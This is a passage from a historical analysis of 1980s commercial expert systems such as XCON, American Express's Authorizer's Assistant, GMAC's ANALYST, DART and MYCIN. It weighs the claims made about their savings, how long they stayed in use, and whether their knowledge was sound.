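The usual date for the end of XCON is the early 1990s, though the evidence for it is thin. Digital was losing money by then, and in 1992 it introduced a new family of processors to succeed the VAX. The personal-computer maker Compaq bought the company in 1998. Digital might have dropped XCON because the products it described were disappearing, so the date alone is not evidence against its rules.

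Later software for configuring complicated products moved away from XCON's method. In *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues class XCON as a rule-based configurator, along with VT, which configured elevators for Westinghouse. Model-based configurators came next, followed by mainstream configuration software. A model-based configurator keeps each part's description and constraints in one place, and a general program works out the arrangement. Adding a new disk drive therefore requires a new description rather than a search through thousands of rules. In 1981, two Digital employees were already rebuilding R1's knowledge in frames, which also keep the facts about one kind of object together, to see how they compared with rules.

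## Systems used in animation, trading and military planning

XCON paid for itself at a company that configured thousands of computers a year, and few companies were in that position. People who think the products worked more widely point to other fields, above all computer animation, finance and military transport, and all three had real successes. But an expert system differed from other software because it contained a specialist's knowledge. A film could be made on a Lisp machine without using such knowledge, and AI researchers could write transport-planning software without including any.

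### Animation on Lisp machines

Symbolics, one of the two MIT companies that sold Lisp machines, also had a graphics division. Former employees of the animation company Triple-I set it up, according to History of CG's *Symbolics Graphics Division*. *Symbolics, Inc*, a page in the archives of ACM SIGGRAPH, the main computer-graphics association, reproduces the company's product descriptions from 1985 and 1986. Symbolics sold four main programs: S-Paint for painting, S-Geometry for building three-dimensional shapes, S-Dynamics for making them move, and S-Render for producing finished frames. History of CG credits Symbolics with the first workstation that could synchronise its video signal with other studio equipment, and the first that could handle high-definition television.

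Artists outside Symbolics also used its machines. Susan Amkraut and Michael Girard designed *Eurhythmy*, a dance film, on a Symbolics 3600 at Ohio State University, then computed the final images on a different make of computer. ACM SIGGRAPH listed the film in *SIGGRAPH 1989 Electronic Theater* (1989), the programme of its annual film show. Symbolics also made its own films, including *Ductile Flow*, shown in 1990. In it, objects drifted along patterns that the computer produced by repeatedly applying a mathematical transformation, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *Ductile Flow*.

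It is less clear how common the machines were in studios. The Lisp blog lemonodor (2002) describes Symbolics graphics as "nearly ubiquitous in broadcast and film animation" in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and says many of the shorts in *The Mind's Eye*, a 1990 video compilation, were made on Symbolics systems. The blogger admits to being fond of three-dimensional graphics in Lisp and gives no count of studios. At least one other film in the 1989 show used Wavefront's software on Hewlett-Packard hardware, so "ubiquitous" is probably too strong.

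The best-known Symbolics film, the three-minute *Stanley and Stella in: Breaking the Ice*, began as marketing. *How Stanley and Stella came together* (1988), an article in the graphics division's newsletter, S-News, recounts that the chairman of Symbolics suggested the idea of making a film to the division's head of research at the 1986 film show, because managers wanted a higher profile among animators. The film premiered at the 1987 show. In Global Wahrman's *Notes on "The Mind's Eye"* (2024), its producer also describes it as a demonstration of the company's graphics products.

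The film's birds and fish came closer to rule-based animation than anything else Symbolics made. Their movement came from experimental programs by Craig Reynolds, as ACM SIGGRAPH's *Stanley and Stella* records. Each of Reynolds's simulated birds, which became known as boids, follows three instructions:

- Steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Match the neighbours' speed and direction.
- Move towards the middle of the group.

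For every frame, the program finds each bird's neighbours and calculates the acceleration each instruction gives the bird. It adds these accelerations in order of priority until they reach the bird's maximum, then moves the bird slightly. This produces a convincing flock without an animator drawing its path. The three instructions, often called rules, are steering formulas. The program has no inference engine, and its formulas came from Reynolds's own model of a flock, not from a specialist's account of how to do a job.

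None of the four commercial programs encoded an animator's judgement either. Harold Cohen's painting program did contain an artist's rules, but it made still pictures, and Cohen wrote it for his own use. The films are therefore good evidence that Lisp and the machines built for it suited interactive graphics, but they are not evidence about encoded expertise. The software outlasted the hardware. Symbolics sold the division to the Japanese-owned firm Nichimen in 1992, and twenty years later a descendant of the programs was still on sale under the name Mirai.

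### Currency dealing at Manufacturers Hanover

Finance is a better test, because several banks and lenders built true expert systems and described them in print. Manufacturers Hanover, a large New York bank, built TARA (Technical Analysis and Reasoning Assistant) to help currency traders decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Technical analysis means forecasting a price from its past movements. TARA's builders admitted that the subject looked unsuitable because the knowledge was fuzzy, no two experts seemed to agree, and the program had to analyse a large volume of data as it arrived. The bank began trading with TARA in May 1988, and within about a year the builders reported that it had repaid its development costs and earned an attractive return.

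That report is hard to interpret. Human traders made the final decisions, and the builders' summary of the results includes no comparison. Luck can also produce a good year. Ignoring trading costs, a desk that places 100 equal bets on currency movements, each no better than a coin toss, will finish ten or more bets ahead about 18 per cent of the time. TARA may well have done better than chance, but a profit over one year would not prove it.

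The bank's second system, Inspector, looked for fraud and rule-breaking by the bank's own traders rather than trying to predict anything. Byrnes, Campfield and colleagues (1990) explain in *Inspector* that 23 offices around the world made thousands of currency deals a day, typically for $5 million to $10 million each, and that no person could check them all. Every night the offices' records went to New York and into a database. Inspector compared them with past trading and printed a list of suspicious deals by 8:30 in the morning. Few fraudulent deals look odd by themselves, so when a deal seemed slightly suspicious, the program searched the database for similar ones before deciding whether to report it.

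Inspector had only 75 rules, which the team wrote with Nexpert, Neuron Data's shell. Some came from the bank's existing policies and others from its senior dealers, managers and auditors. The team also asked these experts to imagine situations that had never happened and should never happen. Inspector needed few rules because the limits for each office were in the database, so one rule could apply to every office. If the limits had been in the rules, a single change might have meant editing more than 35 of them. The first version took over eight hours to run, too long for a morning report. The team cut that to under four by moving part of the analysis into a weekly report and rewriting some of the rest in C.

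Four people, most of them part-time, built Inspector in less than ten months, using about two person-years of work. The bank put it into service in September 1989 and created a post for someone to read its reports and investigate. Byrnes and colleagues argue that catching one bad trade would repay the cost many times over, and that traders who know about the program will behave better. The first argument is roughly right. If a person-year cost $100,000, the labour came to $200,000, which is what a bank would lose on a single $5 million deal that fell four per cent. But they do not report any fraud that Inspector caught. Banks rarely publicise fraud, so this omission is weak evidence either way, and the benefit remains unmeasured.

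Other firms had trouble with trading systems. In *A Little AI Goes a Long Way on Wall Street*, a co-founder of the trading-software firm Integrated Analytics recalled that Inference and the hardware company Lisp Machines took their tools to Wall Street in the late 1980s. When they tried to do something useful with real market data, the Lisp world and Wall Street proved "far from compatible". *AI People Can Use*, from the same book, explains that a tool might have three kinds of truth maintenance, but sending data to another program or doing ordinary mathematics with it was "hopelessly tedious and complex". In 1987 the co-founder's firm began building MarketMind, which watched hundreds or thousands of securities for the patterns traders would look for themselves. The co-founder was selling an alternative to these tools, but ART customers also complained about features they never used.

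### American Express

People also cite Lehman Brothers' K:Base as a success in trading, but Harvey Newquist, who published an AI newsletter, described it as a failure. In *AI at AmEx*, a Dr. Dobb's column from late 1992 or soon after, he attributes K:Base to American Express. Both names may be right, since American Express bought Lehman in 1984, the year he gives for the project. K:Base was a Lisp program meant to get the best value for money transferred between currencies. According to Newquist, the project was too broad and poorly defined, and the company abandoned it amid office politics and accusations that the vendor had promised too much. If he is right, K:Base is evidence of overselling.

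In late 1984 Louis Gerstner, who ran American Express's card and travel division, set up a fund for risky technology. The company chose five of about 80 proposals and expected roughly half of the fund's projects to fail. At first the fund paid all the costs, but some departments treated it as play money. The company then began charging a project's department 40 per cent of the costs and a second interested department 20 per cent.

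The most famous financial expert system of the period was American Express's Authorizer's Assistant. The company's charge cards had no preset spending limit, so somebody had to judge whether an unusual purchase was reasonable. Mainframes approved most purchases automatically and sent a small share to human authorizers. The Authorizer's Assistant took over much of the authorizers' judgement, using rules modelled on the decisions of experienced staff. Its developers built it in ART on a Symbolics machine, ran a pilot, and then rebuilt it to work with the company's IBM mainframes.

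The American Express program had the limits that critics of expert systems would expect. For example, it could not infer anything from the name of the shop where a customer was using the card, or make allowances for a customer in an emergency, such as a parent whose baby had arrived early in the middle of winter. American Express could accept these limits because the program was used alongside people who could make exceptions.

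Newquist wrote that the program did the work of 700 authorizers and that estimates of its savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. Wiseman (2003), in *Authorization Assistance*, quotes an old Computerworld article with the same two figures, and attributes the savings figure to American Express itself. Someone may have calculated the savings from the number of authorizers. If each cost the company $30,000 a year in wages and overheads, 700 would cost $21 million. The 700 may also include people whom American Express never employed but would have needed as its business grew.

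The long service of American Express's Authorizer's Assistant is better evidence. Hernandez telephoned the company after hearing a vendor praise the system, and described the call in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (2001). Marilyn Stark, the director in charge, confirmed that the system had run day and night since the last quarter of 1988, by then on IBM workstations, and that the company had never had to rewrite the original rules. The core program had more than 3,000 rules and the whole system about 35,000, compared with 520 in the prototype, according to the Computerworld article. In April 2003, after the system had been running for more than fourteen years, Jack Gray, who had worked on it since the mid-1980s, told a Lisp mailing list that it was still in use but under review, and that he expected pressure to rewrite it in another language.

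Hernandez had first interviewed the vendor, Richard Barfus, president of MindBox, a descendant of Inference. Barfus said that five people maintained the system, where most companies would need 30 or 40. Stark's published answers do not confirm the figure of five. If it is right, each person maintained at least 600 rules, compared with about 170 for each of Digital's five maintainers in 1980. The difference is plausible because a lender's policies change more slowly than a computer maker's catalogue, and half of XCON's rules changed every year. This system counts against claims that owners could not maintain large rule bases, although few owners had as much money as American Express.

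American Express followed the Authorizer's Assistant with the Credit Assistant, which helped staff review accounts for fraud. Newquist reported that it cut the average number of computer transactions per review from 22 to one. American Express estimated that the system raised productivity by 20 per cent and saved at least $1.4 million a year. That is much less than the sum claimed for the earlier system, but more believable because it is tied to a countable drop in transactions.

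Newquist thought Shearson Lehman, the group's investment division, probably used neural networks more than expert systems, to gain small advantages in managing money that statistical software could not find. Rules suited credit decisions much better than currency forecasting, because a lender can write down its reasons for refusing a purchase, but nobody has a reliable set of rules for predicting where a currency will go next.

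### GMAC's review of car dealers

*ANALYST* (Hutson, 1989) is GMAC's own account of its system, written shortly after the General Motors finance arm put it into service. It explains that GMAC financed about 12,000 dealers and reviewed each at least once a year, spending an average of six or seven hours per review. As managers retired and the business grew, GMAC promoted many of its experienced analysts, and their replacements usually had no training in finance. The novices could calculate ratios but often missed danger signs. Some were too lenient because they feared losing customers, and others were so strict that they drove good dealers to competitors.

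ANALYST encoded the judgement that the novices lacked. Its first rules turned numbers into descriptions, so that 73 days' supply of used cars became "overstock of used cars". Further rules determined whether the dealer, and therefore GMAC, was at risk from having too much money in old stock. Others matched the risk with a remedy, such as selling off the used cars. The last set refined the advice, for instance to selling only cars on hand for more than 30 days, and only to wholesalers. A separate group of rules checked the dealer's figures before the review began, since some were wrong and a few were deliberately false. If the figures suggested trouble, the program prompted for more detail.

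The team built ANALYST with Teknowledge's tool S.1, which could display the rule behind a question. GMAC found this inadequate for its staff, so it wrote its own explanations, with up to three levels of help on each question and notes on the accounting theory involved. Clancey had found the same problem when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. GMAC's explanations were ordinary text, so someone had to keep them consistent with the rules.

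After a pilot in 1988, GMAC installed the system in all 230 of its American branches by December. By the time Hutson wrote, GMAC's analysts had used it to complete 12,000 reviews, more than half of the nearly 20,000 that the company did each year.

GMAC forecast savings of 55,000 hours and at least $2 million a year. Those hours equal about 27 full-time jobs, so time alone would account for the money only if each job cost $73,000 a year. That was probably more than GMAC paid a credit analyst, so the target must have included other benefits, such as no longer running a training course and losing less money to bankrupt dealers. Users told the company that they were already saving time, but Hutson wrote that the full financial effect would not be known for several months.

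This is almost certainly the GMAC project that Denny Brown of Teknowledge described in 2018, since the lender, the task and the main contractors match. Brown called it fraud detection, but Hutson describes it as a credit-risk review in which fraud is a minor part. Brown also said the system had repaid twice its cost before going into service, but that claim rested on the $8 million bankruptcy that a trial version recognised in old accounts. GMAC had already lost that money, so the system had not yet produced a return. If ANALYST prevented one loss of that size every four years, however, it would save a further $2 million a year.

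Brown told the Computer History Museum that a project for Procter & Gamble had an audited return of twice its cost in its first two years, and that the plant manager said the true figure was easily double that. Brown was not free to discuss the project and did not describe what the system did, so outsiders cannot check the audit. Every other return cited in this section is a builder's estimate, a company's forecast or someone's recollection.

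### Planning for the American military

The armed forces looked like natural customers for expert systems because officers change posts often. The historian David Grier told the 2018 meeting that the military worried about turnover among its leaders and about preserving what they knew. The forces worked on the problem, but Reid Smith pointed out that the Army's centre for lessons learned relied mostly on people passing knowledge to other people.

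Strategic Computing, DARPA's 1980s programme, tried to supply software for military planning. Feigenbaum recalled that one of its two themes was to move expert systems into military work, with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed. Researchers had to pass their knowledge on to the contractors. The other theme was parallel computing, which in his words "didn't work out too well".

The military planning projects were grouped under the name "battle management." Contractors built planning aids for the Navy's Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii, including FRESH, an expert system that tracked the readiness of ships and suggested a replacement when a ship could not carry out its assignment. A similar Army project was meant to help commanders plan a land battle, and the Air Force's Pilot's Associate was meant to advise the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Unlike the self-driving vehicle, FRESH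 had the advantages of a narrow field and a staff with a routine problem. Its main benefit was faster staff work, which is hard to value in money.

Sales of AI equipment to defence contractors are poor evidence that expert systems worked, or that the contractors thought they did, because the contractors may have been following government instructions. Fritz Kunze, who ran the Lisp company Franz, told the Computer History Museum that the government went to the large contractors and said, "You guys have to buy LISP workstations." He also said that people at DARPA had steered computer makers towards a rival's version of Lisp, but he had lost business to that rival, so this claim needs more support than the first.

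Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems said he had built a signal-analysis system for $1 million. Five years later, by his account, a senior official three levels above his client thanked him for saving $500 million and ordered two more. McCune could say little about the work, so nobody can check the $500 million or tell how much of the system was rule-based. The repeat order is more persuasive than the savings figure, because the customer knew what the first system had done when it paid for more.

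### How DART worked

The best-known military success is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which American planners used during the 1990–91 deployment to the Persian Gulf. DARPA and an Air Force laboratory sponsored it.

Planners moving an army overseas keep a very large table. Each row lists a unit or a load of supplies, its starting point, the ports or airfields it will pass through and the date commanders need it. The plan works only if there are enough ships and aircraft and the ports can handle what arrives. DART combined this table with an editor and a simulation of the transport network, so planners could change the plan and quickly check whether it would still work.

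Suppose a port can unload 5,000 tons a day, and the plan has 8,000 tons arriving on day 20 and another 8,000 on day 21. The simulation moves the ships through the port in order. By the end of day 21 it has unloaded 10,000 tons, and the last of the remaining 6,000 will not come ashore until day 23. The planner can see which units will be late, send some of them to another port or on an earlier ship, and run the simulation again.

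According to textbook accounts, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, cargo loads and people at a time, and produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. Textbooks usually class it as AI planning, in which programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, rather than applying a specialist's rules. DART's most important parts were the table, the editor and the simulation, which needed accurate figures for capacity and distance but not a logistics officer's rules of thumb. The officer supplied the judgement at the screen. DART is therefore evidence that DARPA's spending on AI could produce something useful in a crisis, but only weak evidence about expert systems.

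### The program that repaid the AI budget

According to a famous claim, DART alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. McCune told the 2018 meeting a similar story about how AI funding survived in 1989. He credited a logistics application, which he called "one tiny part of strategic computing", and said it had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI.

The 1989 story cannot be about DART's wartime record, because Iraq did not invade Kuwait until August 1990. There are three ways to explain the similarity. McCune, speaking 29 years later, may have placed a remark about DART in an earlier meeting. There may have been another logistics program, which he did not name. Or officials may already have been using the argument in 1989 and later applied it to DART. The difference between 25 years in 1989 and 30 years in the early 1990s does not settle the matter,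 because both go back roughly to the early 1960s, when DARPA began funding AI. The first explanation seems the most likely, since DART fits his description and the wording is so close, but McCune worked in military AI at the time and may have known of a program that outsiders did not.

Whichever program it was, the savings would have to come from transport, not office work. A hundred planners at $100,000 a year cost $10 million, far less than 25 years of research. If moving the force to the Gulf cost several billion dollars, a plan that was ten per cent cheaper would have saved several hundred million, and the claim would be possible. But calculating the saving would require knowing what the deployment would have cost without DART, and no such deployment took place.

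The officials who repeated the claim were also defending the next budget, so they had good reason to accept a generous estimate. Phillips notes that DARPA's support for AI had already declined in the late 1970s because the research had produced nothing clearly useful to the military. The claim is good evidence that the officials valued a logistics program, and it may have saved the funding, but it should not be counted as a measured return.

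### Where encoded expertise paid

Finance is the only one of these fields with several deployed systems built on specialists' knowledge, and even there the evidence that people used the systems is much stronger than the evidence of what the systems earned. The successful systems in lending and fraud control, like XCON, handled large numbers of cases already recorded in company databases (here card purchases, currency deals and dealers' accounts), and one bad decision could be expensive. Their rules also mostly expressed the company's own view of an acceptable risk, so an expert could settle a disputed case. TARA's advice had to be right about the market, so an expert could not settle disputes about it in the same way.

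These systems did little to help the companies that made Lisp machines. GMAC ran ANALYST on Sun workstations, Manufacturers Hanover ran Inspector on Digital workstations, and American Express moved the Authorizer's Assistant from Symbolics hardware to IBM hardware.

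## How long ordinary expert systems stayed in use

XCON ran for about ten years and American Express's Authorizer's Assistant for more than fourteen, but people remember these systems partly because they lasted. To learn how long a more typical system stayed in use, a researcher would have to choose a group of systems in advance and check on all of them years later. T. Grandon Gill came closest to doing this in a survey published in MIS Quarterly.

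Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) followed the first wave of commercial systems, built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill used the telephone to trace an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 most of these systems had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. About a third were still thriving.

If the losses were steady, two thirds of the systems in five years is about 20 per cent a year, and half would have gone in a little over three years. Many had been running for some time before 1987, so their full working lives were longer. A system that started work in 1984 and stopped in 1990, for example, lasted six years. But the catalogue could not include systems that had already gone out of use by 1987, and some of its entries may never have been in routine use. In British banking and insurance at that time,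 systems described as operational were often still on trial.

Gill followed only expert systems, so his figures don't show whether other business software of the same age did better. If companies were equally likely to retire an ordinary program in any year, and such programs lasted ten years on average, about 60 per cent would survive any given five years, nearly twice Gill's share. If they lasted five years on average, about 37 per cent would survive, close to what Gill found. Payroll and accounting programs probably lasted well over five years, since a company cannot stop paying its staff. Programs that only gave advice and that people could manage without would be a fairer comparison, and they may have lasted no longer than expert systems.

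### Why owners gave them up

Gill concluded that many of the short-lived systems were abandoned for reasons other than poor performance or poor financial returns. The main causes seemed to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, or the company could not keep the people who had built it. Some projects faltered in the move from development to maintenance, and others were dropped when the organisation's priorities changed.

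If this is right, most of the systems that fell out of use had worked, which is strong evidence against the idea that expert systems gave poor advice. There are three reasons to be cautious, though.

He started from a catalogue of commercial applications, which favours his conclusion. A system that gave bad answers would usually have failed its trials, and its owner would have had no reason to list it. It is therefore unsurprising that few of the listed systems were later abandoned because of technical failure, and this is little evidence about the many prototypes that never went into service.

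The people interviewed by telephone were also describing their own projects. Someone who built a system, or persuaded a company to pay for it, can more easily blame a reorganisation than admit that the rules were a mess. A system may meet its builders' original economic objectives and still become a burden. If it repays its cost in the first year but takes half a programmer's time in the fourth, its owner may reasonably drop it and still truthfully report that it paid for itself.

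The last reason is that "managerial" and "technical" causes overlap. When a developer leaves and nobody else can change the rules, the company has failed to retain its staff, but it has also bought a program that only one person understands. The method deserves some of the blame if an ordinary program would have survived the same departure. A telephone survey is poorly suited to settling this because it takes people with inside knowledge of the systems.

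### Eight systems at Nokia

*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes what became of the eight most influential and widely used expert systems that the writers' group at the Finnish company Nokia developed between 1986 and 1990. All three writers were engineers who had built expert systems there.

| System | Job | Lifetime | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
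| NICAD | Designing boilers and other plant | 1986 to at least 2002 | A separate company turned it into a general design tool |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a Finnish bank | 1986 to 2002 or so | Probably still in use |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | 1987 to at least 2002 | Only the graphical interface survived |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | 1987 to 2002 or so | A separate company took it over |
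| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | 1988 to about 1992 | Use ended |
| CabCon | Designing cables | 1989 to 1996 | Stayed in limited, mostly experimental use |
| DXLib | Finding information in technical manuals | 1990 to at least 2002 | Still in use |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | 1990 to about 1997 | Ended as sales of fixed exchanges declined |

Five of the eight systems were still in use after more than ten years, if the two uncertain cases are included. That is a better record than Gill's, as expected when a group selects its own successes. But much of what remained in use was no longer an expert system. RFT had contained design rules from experienced engineers for less experienced staff elsewhere to use. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem. A second set of rules, meant to hide the details of the separate design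 tools, worked in pilot cases but proved too inflexible and sometimes confused users. People kept only the part that let them draw and edit circuit diagrams on a screen.

Nokia Planner changed in the same way. Its builders meant it to automate project planning, then shifted their effort to displaying the plan. The finished program could schedule tasks automatically, but users mostly moved them by hand because that gave them more flexibility. The domain knowledge in RFT, Nokia Planner and CabCon turned out to matter less than the team had expected, and all three became single programs without a separate knowledge base. If asked by telephone, Nokia would still have reported RFT as in use, and some of Gill's surviving third may have been systems of this kind.

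CabCon shows how a technical fault can look like a problem with users. Its rules could not produce enough kinds of cable to suit the designers, and without a graphical interface its proposed designs were clumsy to correct. Each fault made the other worse. A manager asked years later could accurately have said that the users never accepted it. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, used the records of systems from the early and mid-1980s to test an idea from research on job design, that people are more willing to keep using a program that gives them more control over their work or makes it less routine. He found significant relationships between the way a system changed its users' jobs and whether they were still using it years later. This supports him on the importance of acceptance, but it also means that acceptance depends partly on how the program works, which its designers decide.

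Nurminen and colleagues, engineers at Nokia, thought knowledge bases cost even more to maintain than ordinary software, for which some estimates put maintenance at 70 per cent of the lifetime cost. One reason was the interaction between rules, which had also caused trouble in MYCIN and XCON. Another was that specialists in the same field approach it differently, so a knowledge base built with one expert and maintained with another may become inconsistent. A company that loses the developer of a rule base may therefore need a second specialist who thinks like the first, whereas another competent programmer could take over a payroll program.

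Expert systems could survive a change of staff. *Evolutionary Steps in Expert Systems Projects* describes two successful projects, one at General Electric Motors that helped engineer customers' orders and one at IBM that managed logistics. In both, people moved on and others took over their duties, which the paper treats as a normal stage of such projects. Both companies had support from senior managers and a talented team drawn from several disciplines. Digital also handed XCON over to new maintainers. Staff changes were most dangerous for the many systems that depended on one person.

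DXCON is the clearest case of the last cause, a change in priorities. Nokia used it to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges. Some operations still took half an hour after several rounds of optimisation, but Nokia stopped using it because the business it served was shrinking, and a better method of storing knowledge would not have kept it in use.

The Nokia engineers' conclusions give some support to both sides. They thought developing an expert system differed little from developing any other software, and that the field's mistake may have been to invent its own processes and tools. They also thought if-then rules suited engineering badly, because engineers' knowledge concerns objects, formulas and numbers. Only MATIAS, of the eight systems, used if-then rules successfully in service. Most of its few thousand rules came from written loan policies and regulations, and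 even so they were hard to check and maintain. The engineers built these systems themselves, and all eight came from one research group, so their experience can show how Gill's causes work but not how common each one was.

Gill's survey is good evidence that owners rarely abandoned a deployed system because its advice was wrong. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that rules were unusually hard to hand over and keep up to date, because two of his four causes, the loss of developers and the move to maintenance, are what one would expect if that claim were true.

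### How many systems were in use

The catalogue covered only part of what companies had built. Paul Harmon, the newsletter editor who later doubted that the demand had ever existed, was more hopeful in 1990. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now*, he estimated that several hundred medium-sized to large systems were working on important tasks, along with several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as staffing a help desk or tracing equipment faults. Manufacturers, the armed forces and other government bodies accounted for well over half of the use. Harmon called his method "less than scientific". He had asked vendors and some of their customers for figures and adjusted the results until they more or less agreed. The earlier estimates he had been able to check had usually been a little high.

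Harmon thought companies were growing more confident in the technology, and he expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better years. Many of the systems Gill studied fell out of use in those years. Both men could be right, because the number of systems in use can grow even while individual systems are quickly abandoned. At Gill's rate of loss, a country with 3,000 working systems would need 600 new ones a year to maintain that number, and companies were still building them in 1990.

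The published record contains far fewer systems. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* counts 440 with published reports of their use, and 97 per cent of the papers date from 1986 or later. That total is close to Harmon's several hundred larger systems, which suggests that the small ones seldom got into print.

Du Pont shows how many systems the published record could be missing. *Understanding the factors important to expert systems success* reports that the company had implemented more than 1,200 expert systems since 1986, nearly three times the published total for all businesses. The research covered 130 of them, and Nurminen and colleagues note that most were very small and the work of one person. The 1,200 also includes any systems that Du Pont had since stopped using. If it added them evenly over ten years and stopped using them at Gill's rate, about 500 would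 still have been in use at the end. The true number could be higher, since a small system has fewer rules to go out of date, or lower, since its only author might leave.

A survey by the newsletter Nikkei AI found 332 expert systems in use in Japan, up from 250 a year earlier, Tech Monitor reported. It covered 160 companies that were running or developing such systems, an average of about two each. Their biggest complaints were that many of the tools were full of bugs and had inadequate user interfaces, which were faults in the products rather than in how customers managed them. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed projects for the Alvey programme and found that those in operation were relatively simple. They thought this could help correct executives' misconceptions about the technology, but they wanted companies to treat simple systems as a step towards more significant ones.

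Thousands of expert systems appear to have gone into service, most of them small, but how long the small ones lasted is unknown. Gill's one-third figure applies to systems important enough for someone to have listed them in 1987.

### What lists of successes leave out

John Durkin's *Expert systems: a view of the field* (1996) called reports of the technology's decline "greatly exaggerated" and cited survey results showing impressive growth as researchers developed new systems. This is also compatible with Gill's result, because a survey of development counts the systems people start, and its total can only go up unless it subtracts those no longer in use.

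*Building AI Applications* (Smith and Eckroth, 2017), co-written by Reid Smith of Schlumberger, reviews three decades of deployed AI, drawing on the proceedings that a conference on such applications had published since 1989. The range of applications grew many times over in that period. Smith and Eckroth explain how changes in computing made the systems easier to build, then use the experience to advise future builders.

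Conference papers have the same weakness as *The Rise of the Expert Company*, since they show what can work but not how often. A team whose program fell out of use in its third year has little to report and may have disbanded. Vendors had even less reason to list an abandoned system in a catalogue. Authors also tend to write soon after a system goes into service. The accounts of Inspector and ANALYST both appeared within about a year of that point, when even a short-lived system would usually still be running.

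The same gap weakens the advice, because only a study that includes failures can show whether a factor made a difference. Suppose that nine out of ten successful projects had a strong sponsor inside the company, but so did nine out of ten failures. Having a sponsor then made no difference. Nurminen and colleagues report that Duchessi and O'Keefe compared three successes with three failures at three companies. The differences included management support, an urgent problem and benefits that the company could demonstrate.

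The Du Pont research, which measured success by user satisfaction, found no such effect from managers' support, although seven of the nine factors it tested did matter. Both findings may hold, because a program that one employee writes in a few weeks needs far less backing from managers than one that takes a team two years. But satisfaction is an awkward measure of whether a system stayed in use, since it is easy to miss the people who have stopped using it.

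*Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) appeared in the same issue of MIS Quarterly as Gill's survey. Some of its recommendations match Gill's account, such as shaping what users expect and understanding how a system will change their jobs. Others concern the method itself: choosing better specialists to interview, being stricter about which shells a company buys, and fitting the technique to the problem. A company that followed all of this advice would have managed its project well and avoided tasks for which rules were the wrong tool.

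## Whether the knowledge in the systems was sound

Gill had to rely on what owners said about programs that had already passed their trials. Researchers put a few systems, most of them medical, through harder tests, some with outside judges and human competitors. These tests help to assess a common defence of the boom, that the encoded knowledge was right even where the business failed. "Right" could mean that the rules were correct when written, covered enough of the field, or were still correct years later. A knowledge base could easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

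### MYCIN against the specialists

By the late 1970s the Stanford group had extended MYCIN from blood infections to meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treating it before the laboratory has identified the organism, so it is a good test of judgement. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's drug choices with those of doctors.

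A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. The researchers summarized what was known about each patient before treatment began. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from these summaries alone. The treatments the hospital had actually given made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, rated the 100 prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and did not know that a computer had written any of them.

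| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better, out of 80 | Cases where most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 2 between them |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
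| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The researchers' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is unsurprising given the student's score. It did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, and the safest reading is that it was about as good.

In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win over a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges wanted a second drug or a different combination until the laboratory results came back. Penicillin would have worked each time. The hospital's own doctors also covered every treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing broadly, giving two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

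MYCIN's score of 65 per cent in the meningitis study looks low for an expert. Two earlier evaluations, on blood infections, had produced approval of about 75 per cent, which disappointed the Stanford group because it wanted 90 per cent before letting doctors use the program on patients. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the group's book about MYCIN, explains that the meningitis study changed the group's view of what was achievable. The judges disagreed too much for anyone to score 90 per cent. A graduate student, Reed Letsinger, reanalysed the ratings and found that any two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. The judges accepted 53.5 per cent of the prescriptions they rated (428 of 800), and two people accepting at that rate at random would agree about half the time. In 22 instances a judge gave different ratings to identical treatments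 for the same patient.

Disagreement on this scale pulls everyone's score towards the middle, so the study could distinguish specialists from students but could hardly rank the specialists. Letsinger also treated the judges' own recommendations as entries, scored by the other judges. The judges averaged 70 per cent, and half of them outscored all ten original prescribers, including MYCIN. This comparison slightly favours the judges because it leaves out nine recommendations that matched nobody else's, but it still suggests that the best specialists in the country were somewhat ahead of the program.

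The MYCIN study tested only part of a doctor's job, because someone else had already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and written it down. Yu and colleagues could reply that the program did not depend on any one observation. In one case a purple rash pointed to meningococcal infection, but MYCIN would have treated for it even without the rash, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid. They acknowledged that ten cases were few, but reported that several hundred others had confirmed the program's competence, though without the same blinded comparison.

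### How much the certainty factors mattered

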